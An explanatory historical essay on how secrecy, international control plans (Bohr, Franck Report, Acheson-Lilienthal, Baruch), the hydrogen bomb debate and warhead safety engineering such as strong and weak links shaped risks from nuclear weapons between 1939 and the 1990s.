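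Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just found a better way to organise secrecy. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. He expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates. The scheme was voluntary, and within a few weeks it covered all American fission research. The collapse of France helped, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

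The committee succeeded where Szilard had failed in 1939 partly because it needed the cooperation of only one country's editors and physicists. How much the committee kept from Germany is less clear. By Ord's account, German scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb for themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner. The neptunium paper, which had caused so much alarm, seems to have gone unnoticed in the countries that could have used it. Soviet scientists found it three years later, after their spies had told them about plutonium.

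### The graphite measurement

Graphite provides the best evidence that withholding a result made a difference. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they are more likely to cause further fissions. If the moderator absorbs too many neutrons, the reaction dies out. Graphite, a form of carbon, was fairly easy to obtain, though it had to be unusually pure. Heavy water, made with a heavy form of hydrogen, also works well, but the world's main plant for making it was in Norway.

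In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the Columbia group, then asked Fermi to withhold it, and he did. Later that year German physicists measured a much higher figure, which was wrong, perhaps because their graphite was impure. The German project abandoned graphite and relied on heavy water. It never got enough heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that produced it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

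Ord also thinks that Fermi's silence probably forced the Germans to depend on heavy water. But he reports that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the Germans don't appear to have noticed. So they might have overlooked Fermi's figure too, although a result from a Nobel laureate would probably have attracted more attention.

Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but set it aside because they assumed that a reactor would use an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which cannot work with natural uranium. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes the German physicist Werner Heisenberg considering both graphite and heavy water in the autumn of 1939, so heavy water was already an option before the faulty measurement. Even with a working graphite reactor, Germany would have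 needed enormous plants and a way to make plutonium explode properly.

The secrecy therefore probably helped the Allies by leaving a German mistake about graphite uncorrected, though it did not cause the mistake. It also left the same mistake uncorrected in Britain, where scientists underrated graphite and followed the French towards heavy water until the Americans told them about the error.

### What silence gave away

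Rivals can infer secret work from the absence of papers. Ord reports that Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because well-known physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals. Histories usually credit this inference to the physicist Georgi Flerov, who wrote to Stalin about uranium in April 1942. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023) quotes Flerov's letter, in which he mocked the argument that an atomic bomb was too good to be true because nature seldom favours people.

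Szilard drew a similar conclusion about Germany. In drafts from April 1940, held in the papers of Joliot and Szilard, he cites reports that Germany was preventing publications on uranium and doing the work in secret. He saw this as a reason for physicists elsewhere to reconsider publishing. Each side's silence could therefore alarm the other, even though both meant only to protect themselves.

Flerov's inference may not have changed Soviet policy much, because Soviet leaders had better evidence. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, had given them a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb. By early 1942 their spies had told them that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one. Deleting published information could also be revealing. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, its account of the bomb project.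 The first release included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a technical problem that officials had meant to keep secret, and they removed the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

By then the secrecy protected the lead of the United States and, to some extent, its British ally, whereas Szilard's 1939 plan would have shared results among laboratories in four countries. Wellerstein told Grace that control of the secrecy passed from individuals to the journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the army. The physicists who started it thought it would be temporary. By a common estimate, spies shortened the lead by one to two years, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb in 1949.

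This kind of secrecy fits Bostrom's exception for a responsible country that gets ahead of its enemies. It slows rivals while the leader continues its own research as fast as it can. A few people, including Bohr, used the time to think about protection, in his case through international control, but most of the scientists spent it building the bomb.

### A large project and a small safety study

Between the discovery of fission and August 1945, the United States spent $1.83 billion on the bomb (about $30 billion in 2016 prices), almost all of it in the last three years, during the Manhattan Project. Ord calculates that spending peaked at about 0.4% of national income in 1944, when the project employed some 125,000 people, or 0.2% of the country's workers. (Clancy's shares are about half as large.) Roughly 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, but only a handful of physicists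 studied whether the first explosion might destroy the world.

In the summer of 1942, a group under Oppenheimer and Teller was considering whether a fission explosion could set off a hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, so it might start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. The reaction could spread only if each burning region heated the matter around it enough to ignite it before too much energy escaped.

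Oppenheimer took the danger seriously enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The group immediately did more calculations and concluded that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller had deliberately made very pessimistic assumptions.

In this case, protective research came first, about three years before the test of July 1945. The timing was essential because ignition was a step risk in McAleese's sense, and nobody could have studied it after it happened. The work also shows how closely safety and capability can be connected. Teller found the danger while designing a more powerful weapon, and the reassuring answer allowed the bomb project to continue.

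Ord is not satisfied with how the physicists checked their 1942 calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and they had strong reasons to want an answer that let them carry on. He compares their work with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the explosion was three times as large as the 5 million tons of TNT that American scientists had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. The 1942 calculation addressed a different question and may have had a much wider margin for error, but nobody outside the project could check that margin, and even a small chance of a mistake matters if it could end humanity.

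Ord suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the best case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. It could have done both in secret, at very little cost for a project of its size. But American caution could not have protected anyone from a careless test elsewhere. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later recalled that Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether scientists could be certain of controlling a chain reaction.

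### Fear of a German bomb

Many of the scientists worked on the bomb because they expected Germany to build one. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees whose calculations in 1940 started the British project, argued that no shelter would be effective against such a weapon and that the best reply would be to threaten to use a similar one. Expecting a German bomb was reasonable given what the scientists knew. Germany had begun official work in 1939 and had enough industry to spend more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But it gave its uranium research a lower priority in 1942 and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

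The Allies did surprisingly little to find this out. They put great effort into sabotaging the heavy water plant, but did not seriously spy on the German project until their armies advanced in 1944. Meanwhile, fear led to further dangerous work. By mid-1943 some American scientists worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, so they began working out which substances would make the best poison and how to spread it. They stopped when further analysis suggested that such a German attack was unlikely.

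Secrecy hid the weakness of the German project, and knowing about it might have reassured the Allies. But more openness could have made this race worse. Ord thinks that if German leaders had known how well the American project was going in 1942, they would very likely have expanded their own. Each government would have gained from knowing the state of the other's project, so neither could safely reveal the truth about its own.

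Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. He may have overestimated his part, since Wellerstein told Grace that British scientists did far more than Einstein's letter to start the bomb project. By the time the Allies learned how far behind Germany was, fear of Germany was no longer their only reason to finish the bomb. Before the atomic bombing of Japan, James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the project.

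## Plans to control the bomb, 1944 to 1952

In 1944, while most Manhattan Project scientists hurried to finish the bomb, Niels Bohr tried to interest governments in controlling it. He had escaped from occupied Denmark the previous autumn and learned of the project when he reached England. He wanted the Allies to approach the Soviet Union about control before the weapon was ready, because he expected agreement to become much harder afterwards.

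### Bohr's case for early openness

Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of his wartime memoranda. He argued that the American lead could not last, because the project, though huge, was smaller than people might have expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. A permanent danger to everyone could therefore outweigh any temporary advantage. To prevent a secret arms race, governments would have to share scientific information and open their major industrial plants, including military ones, to international supervision. A standing committee of experts would adjust the controls as the technology changed. Bohr thought supervision could work because making the explosive material requires distinctive plants.

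Bohr's most original argument was about timing. He thought other governments would take an early approach as friendly advice, but would see it as coercion if it came from a country with a finished bomb. The first conversations would not have to reveal technical secrets, because the Allies could ask how each government would respond if the possibilities that physicists had discussed before the war came true. Bohr also knew several leading Soviet physicists. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood.

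Roosevelt listened to Bohr in August 1944. A month later, he and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

Their secrecy kept less from Stalin than they supposed. His spies had already told him about the project, so an early approach would have given away little. But Stalin probably would not have opened Soviet industry to foreigners in return. His government depended on secrecy at home, so openness would have harmed it far more than the United States.

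### The Franck Report

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to predict what would happen without control. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) estimated that after the first demonstration of a bomb, other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Foreign scientists already knew the basic facts, and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, almost certainly had uranium. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the shorter estimate was about right.

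The committee, which included Szilard, did not expect a larger stockpile to keep the United States safe. A rival that feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps with bombs already hidden in American cities. The only physical protection the members could think of was to disperse industry and people so widely that no 500 square miles of the country would be worth attacking, and they admitted that the difficulties of doing so were staggering.

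Franck and his colleagues advised against a surprise attack on Japan and suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control, if such control was possible. If it was impossible, an early display would start the arms race sooner, and the United States would do better to keep rivals uncertain. But in that case, they wanted to use the extra time to increase capability by building up American stocks of nuclear explosive.

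### Which activities were dangerous

After the war, officials and scientists tried to work out what control would require. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946. The most thorough came from five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was the main influence on its ideas. After about seven weeks of work, the consultants presented their plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

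The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into an explosive, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium. Anyone who controlled the world's uranium could therefore control the bomb, and the consultants expected this to remain true for at least a decade or two.

They divided making a bomb into three problems: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning it into a weapon. They called an activity dangerous if it solved any of these problems, or could do so after minor changes. By this test, a uranium mine was dangerous even if its owner had no reactor. The test also covered enrichment plants (which increase the proportion of uranium-235), reactors that made plutonium, the plants that extracted it, and research on atomic explosives.

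The safe activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. Large power reactors were a marginal case. The consultants would have let nations run them under licence, with some supervision, if the fuel was unsuitable for bombs. But this fuel had to come from dangerous plants, which would generate about as much power as the safe reactors. Roughly half of all nuclear power would therefore have belonged to an international monopoly.

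### Why inspection was not enough

Most people who wanted control had imagined a treaty banning bombs, with inspectors to check on national nuclear industries. Barnard and his colleagues began with the same idea and rejected it unanimously. A power programme and a bomb require mostly the same work. An inspector at a legal plutonium reactor would have to judge what its owner intended to do with the plutonium.

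The inspection would also have been very intrusive. By one estimate, guarding against theft at one nationally run enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they could hardly look for a factory that used a principle they didn't know. Each nation would suspect others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

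The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the mines and run all the dangerous plants. Nobody would then need to judge intentions, because opening a uranium mine without the Authority would itself be a violation. Noticing an unauthorised mine is much easier than proving that a legal one is supplying a secret bomb programme. The Authority would also do research, including on explosives, so that its staff would recognise new ways of evading the rules. Good scientists might want to join an organisation that developed nuclear medicine and power as well as enforcing the rules.

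This was excellent protective research. It changed who could legally do the work, which reduced verification from an almost impossible problem to a difficult one.

### The risks of sharing plants and knowledge

No international guard could have stopped a great power from seizing the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one country seized those within its borders, others could seize theirs. They hoped the seizure would give the others enough warning to respond.

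But spreading the plants would also spread the means of making bombs. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, said in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. He thought it might need perhaps only twelve months if it seized one of the Authority's plants, or less if it had prepared in secret.

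Sharing knowledge had a similar drawback. Other governments could not judge the plan without learning some American secrets, and Acheson's committee estimated that these first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The committee accepted this spillover from protective work to capability because the American monopoly was going to end anyway.

Denaturing was supposed to reduce the danger by mixing the explosive material with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight), so that it could still fuel a reactor but was no longer suitable for a bomb. Barnard and his colleagues thought that separating the two again would take complex plants and considerable skill. If a country diverted the fuel from one large power reactor, it might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

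They warned that better bomb designs might someday use denatured material, and Baruch thought the public had overestimated denaturing. The doubts were justified for plutonium, where denaturing gave much less protection than its advocates had hoped. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains much more of the unwanted isotope than weapons plutonium does. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium has given real protection, and most power reactors now run on such a mixture.

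### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal design when he addressed the United Nations on 14 June 1946, but he was less insistent on ownership. He spoke of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities and let the arrangements for mines depend on local conditions. His main addition was swift and certain punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing a plant. He wanted no country to be able to veto these penalties, although the United Nations Charter allowed each of the five great powers to block action against itself.

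This had some logic, since a twelve-month warning is of little use if the other countries spend the year arguing. But only a war could have punished a great power determined to build bombs, and a vote at the United Nations would have made little difference to whether one broke out. Under the consultants' plan, a violation would already have warned everyone and left them free to act. The veto clause added little security and gave the Soviet Union an easy objection. Many delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

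### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported (Smith, 1946). The Soviet government wanted the ban to come first, while the Americans wanted working controls before they gave up their bombs.

Both countries might have been better off once either plan was fully working, but the order of steps in each would have left at least one of them worse off in the meantime. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to geologists and handed over its uranium early on, while the United States still had bombs and perhaps went on making them. Barnard and his colleagues had assured American readers that their country would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway,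 and Soviet readers could see that this would put their own country at a disadvantage. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without a reliable way to check that nobody else was building any. American forces were also leaving Europe while large Soviet armies remained, and OSTI's *International Control* gives this as a reason why the United States would not give up its deterrent.

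Archival documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show some of the argument in Moscow. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. The Soviet Union may have meant this only to answer American criticism. At the end of December, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

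A better-drafted plan would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, partly because Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American weapons. The consultants did much to explain how control could work, but neither government wanted control enough to take the first risk.

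### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet test ended the American monopoly and set off a debate about the hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the "Super". In October 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran nuclear weapons research, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the weapon. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it.

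In the same report, the members asked for studies of how to produce more fissile material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. They objected to the hydrogen bomb in particular because its explosive power had no natural limit. The main fuel would be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with some tritium, a still heavier form that ignites more easily. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a larger explosion. The committee expected a bomb several hundred times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. It thought a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

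Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never building the Super. They thought that an American Super would not deter Soviet scientists from building their own, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its many atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

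Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing". Yet they wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They suggested that the president invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. Fermi later testified that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (quoted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

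The proposed pledge did not need an international authority or inspectors, because each country could watch for tests from a distance. The whole committee agreed that nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, and that developing a workable bomb might take many tests. Fermi and Rabi added that existing instruments would very probably detect a test from outside the country's borders, which was how the Americans had just discovered the Soviet atomic test. The pledge required Stalin only to forgo testing the weapon, whereas Baruch's plan had required him to admit foreigners to Soviet mines and factories.

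A country could still have done everything short of a test without breaking the pledge, and then tested when it was ready. The best safeguard was for the other side to continue its own research, which would have made the pledge a limit on testing more than on knowledge. Edward Teller had objected more broadly in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, they could only delay it by some years, and that international control would be more stable if people knew the full extent of the danger.

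Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and they had said yes, although they did not know whether anyone could. In August 1950 it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950). Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much more promising design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses separate fusion fuel.

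### The proposal to postpone the first test

In 1952 Acheson, now secretary of state, appointed a panel on disarmament, again with Oppenheimer as chairman. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war. The panel proposed postponing the first test of the new design, planned for early November. They hoped to use the time to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. The presidential election was only days after the planned test, and Bush thought the next president should make so important a decision.

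The case for monitoring such an agreement from outside was stronger than in 1949, because an explosion in the megaton range (equal to millions of tons of TNT) would be even harder to hide than the Soviet atomic test. Bush later testified that a ban on further tests was the only kind of agreement he had thought possible with the Soviet Union at the time, because everyone would have known immediately if either side broke it.

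Truman's senior officials rejected the delay. On 1 November 1952, the United States exploded a 10.4-megaton device on a Pacific atoll, with roughly 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The device was far too bulky to use as a weapon. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953. An aircraft could have carried it, but its yield was only about 0.4 megatons, and most of the energy came from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of the more powerful two-stage type on 22 November 1955, with a yield of 1.6 megatons.

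### Whether there was a missed chance

Some participants and historians later concluded that the United States had made a mistake. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judged that the committee's opposition in 1949 appeared to have been right. McGeorge Bundy, secretary of the 1952 panel, wrote thirty years later of a missed chance to stop the hydrogen bomb.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, disagreed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet project, already understood what the weapon could do, and that nothing would have persuaded them to give it up. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and quickly exploited it. The timing supports him. According to the Cold War International History Project's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Soviet work on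 the bomb had begun in 1948, so it was not a response to Truman's announcement.

Sakharov's evidence about what Stalin would have done is strong, and it weighs heavily against the hope of setting an example. It is a weaker objection to the 1952 proposal, because a short delay would have been fairly safe even if Stalin had cheated. Two weeks after the hydrogen test, the United States exploded a pure fission bomb of about 0.5 megatons, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. It also had a large lead in atomic weapons and a thermonuclear device ready to test. If a Soviet explosion had ended the agreement, American scientists could probably have responded within months.

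Stalin also died in March 1953, four months after the American test. If Truman had postponed the test for a year, the Soviet decision would have fallen to Stalin's successors. They might well have refused, since their own bomb was nearly ready and Beria ran the project until his arrest in June. But they did not all share Stalin's views. In March 1954 the new premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would mean the end of civilisation, though his colleagues soon made him retract it.

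## Preventing accidental nuclear explosions

After the plans for international control failed, the United States could still act without Soviet consent to make its own weapons less likely to explode by accident. Every government fears such accidents, so warhead safety should be one of the easiest kinds of protective research to support. American engineers found good solutions, but much of the stockpile went without them for decades.

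In most warheads, a shell of ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium, called the pit. To cause a nuclear explosion, electrical detonators have to set off the shell evenly on all sides so that it crushes the pit inwards. Engineers had to guard against a crash or fire setting off the high explosive directly, and against it sending stray electricity to the detonators, which would then fire the explosive as its designers intended.

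### From capsules to sealed weapons

Some early American bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, which the crew usually inserted during the flight. Raymond Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, describes the arrangement in a chapter of Anderson, Bloyer and colleagues' *Project on Nuclear Issues* (2012). If the aircraft crashed before the crew inserted the capsule, the high explosive might go off, but it would have no capsule to crush and so could not cause a nuclear explosion. But handling the capsules exposed workers to radiation, and nobody could insert one into a missile warhead in flight. By the early 1960s the United States was deploying sealed weapons, which had the nuclear material inside from the start. These were ready for immediate use but lacked the simple protection of keeping the nuclear material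 separate.

Designers relied instead on one-point safety. If the high explosive detonates at a single point, as it might when a fragment hits it, it crushes the pit unevenly, and in a well-designed warhead the chain reaction dies out almost at once. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, reprints the 1968 American standard, which requires that a detonation at any one point have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

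One-point safety covers only a detonation that starts at a single point in a single weapon. In 1960, and again in 1975, scientists at Los Alamos worried that an accident to one weapon could set off others beside it, which they called POPCORN. The standard does not rule this out, because a neighbouring explosion might strike a warhead in several places at once. It also gives no protection if electricity reaches the detonators, because they would then set off the explosive everywhere at the right moment.

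### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. Sandia's reports on the accident, which the National Security Archive (2022) posted with commentary, describe what happened to each device in the bombs.

In the first bomb, safing pins held a generator's arming rods in place. When the aircraft broke apart, it pulled out the pins, much as a deliberate release would have done. The bomb then went through its normal sequence. Its 100-foot parachute opened, and several other devices started working, including a thermal battery, which gives no power until triggered. The last obstacle to an explosion was the arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit. It was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode, and it landed almost intact.

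The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. The bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The high explosive did not detonate in either bomb.

Parker Jones, a safety official at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) summarises his memo. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one was not effective in the air and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Jones thought a short circuit in the switch could have been "bad news – in spades", as quoted in The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013).

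The switch worked, and the reports do not show that it was about to fail. But the bomb was less safe than its number of safety mechanisms suggested. Several of them responded to the physical signs of a release, which a disintegrating bomber also produces, so one event could defeat them together. The switch needed only a simple electrical signal to move to "arm", and damaged wiring can sometimes supply one.

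### Palomares, Thule and the limits of 1968

Two later accidents scattered plutonium over wide areas. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain, and high explosive went off when bombs hit the ground. The Americans removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule air base in Greenland, and the clean-up took four months. Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, writes in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* that these are the only two accidents in which the high explosive of a nuclear warhead has detonated. (In several earlier accidents, the explosive went off in bombs without their capsules.) He points out that neither the Palomares nor the Thule accident could have happened if the United States had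 not flown nuclear weapons in peacetime.

Both bombers were on airborne alert, a programme that kept loaded aircraft in the air in case of a Soviet attack. The United States ended it the day after the Thule crash. Ending the flights immediately improved safety more than several years of work on new hardware could have, but the decision came only after two disasters.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance that faulty components would cause a premature nuclear explosion. In normal storage and operation, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash, fire or lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the warhead receives the signal that prepares it for use. Stevens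 (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the work on these limits to 1967 and 1968, so the work began before the Thule crash.

The official American list for 1950 to 1980 has 32 nuclear weapon accidents, which gives a rough idea of how much the second limit matters. If each accident had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in the whole series would have been about 0.003%. If each had carried a chance of one in a hundred, it would have been:

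1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27%

Not all 32 accidents involved a complete weapon, so this calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect. If only 20 of them did, the second figure would fall to 18%. But some accidents involved several weapons, each of which could have gone off.

The lack of accidental nuclear explosions, though reassuring, can't show that the weapons met the limit. Even if each accident had a 9% chance of causing one, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through 32 accidents without an explosion. Ending airborne alert helped because total risk grows with the number of accidents. If each has a one in a hundred chance of causing a nuclear explosion, eight accidents carry a total risk of about 8%.

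### Strong links and weak links

Designers had mostly protected each weapon against particular conditions, but accidents kept producing conditions they hadn't planned for. In December 1964 a bomber caught fire in an accident on an icy runway in Indiana, exposing its five bombs to extreme cold and then intense heat, and nobody had designed them to withstand both. In 1968 Sandia formed a group to study how weapons behave in accidents, and by 1972 its engineers had developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety, a general scheme meant to work even in accidents nobody had imagined.

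The parts needed to fire the detonators sit inside an exclusion region, surrounded by barriers that keep out electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links, built to stay open in a wide range of accidents. One closes only after an operator enters a specific coded signal, and the other only if the weapon moves as it would in its intended flight, such as with the right acceleration or spin. Designers choose signals that ordinary electrical supplies and accidents are very unlikely to produce, so a downed power line touching the weapon should not close either switch.

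A long fire could eventually destroy the strong links or the barriers. The exclusion region therefore also contains a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to explode but that fails at a lower temperature. It could be a capacitor, which stores the electricity for firing. By the time the fire has damaged the strong links, the weapon can no longer go off. In Anderson and colleagues, Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel padlock and the weak link to an ice cream bar. Designers have to make sure that the weak link always fails first.

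Engineers allow each strong link a failure chance of at most one in a thousand in an accident. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

If two safety switches fail independently, each no more than once in a thousand times, the chance that both fail is at most one in a million, which meets the limit. In normal conditions, a third switch with the same failure rate brings the chance down to one in a billion. Using two switches also makes testing more practical. Showing with 95% confidence that a switch fails no more than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials, far more than the number of weapons anyone would build.

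But multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If one accident in 10,000 has an unforeseen effect that closes both switches at once, the total chance is about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times the limit, however well each switch did in its own tests. Goldsboro was a warning about this kind of shared failure. The Drell panel accepted the two-switch design as technically sound but acknowledged that nobody can confirm such small probabilities for every possible accident.

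### Less sensitive explosives

Enhanced nuclear detonation safety does not stop a crash from setting off the high explosive and spreading plutonium. Insensitive high explosive greatly reduces this risk. According to the House Armed Services Committee's report, an impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional high explosive, while it takes about 1,200 miles an hour to detonate the insensitive kind. If the explosive in a typical warhead detonates, it can contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre if the warhead only burns. Later designers added fire-resistant pits, which can contain molten plutonium through several hours of burning aircraft fuel. These pits don't survive a detonation, so they are useful mainly in warheads that also have insensitive explosive.

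The new protections reached the stockpile slowly. The first bomb with enhanced nuclear detonation safety entered service in 1977, 16 years after Goldsboro and nine years after Walske's limits. Insensitive explosive followed in 1979. At the beginning of 1990, only 52% of American weapons had enhanced nuclear detonation safety and 25% had insensitive explosive. The protection gap for sealed weapons as a whole had therefore lasted about three decades and was still open.

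### Always and never

The armed forces want a weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never works otherwise. These aims conflict because every safeguard in the firing system adds a part that can fail when the order is genuine. If two strong links each work 999 times in 1,000, together they will block about two genuine orders in 1,000.

Designers at Livermore found that the W47, the first warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, was not one-point safe, and a moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958 kept them from proving a new design. They put a wire that absorbs neutrons inside the hollow pit, so that an accident could not start a large chain reaction. When the warhead armed, a small motor was supposed to pull out the wire. But the wire became brittle in storage, and engineers did not realise until the mid-1960s that it would often break and leave pieces inside.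 By common estimates, this safety device would have caused between half and three-quarters of the affected warheads to fail.

Walske's one-point standard, issued soon afterwards, required the nuclear design itself to provide the safety, without a separate safing device. This avoided a repeat of the W47's problems, but it may have been too strict. Kidder reports that mechanical safing of this general kind had worked successfully for more than 20 years, and he recommended it as a temporary protection for older weapons. The Drell panel also wanted the government to reconsider the rule. It thought keeping the plutonium physically apart from the explosive until arming, much as the old capsules had, might be worth some loss of reliability.

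Making a warhead safer can also reduce a missile's range or explosive power. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds of the energy of conventional explosive per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the government chose conventional explosive for the W88, the new warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. With insensitive explosive, each missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, lose perhaps 10% of its range, or carry warheads with a modestly lower yield. The government judged the safety gain too small to justify any of these losses, because missiles on submarines are much less likely than bombs on aircraft to be in a crash or fire.

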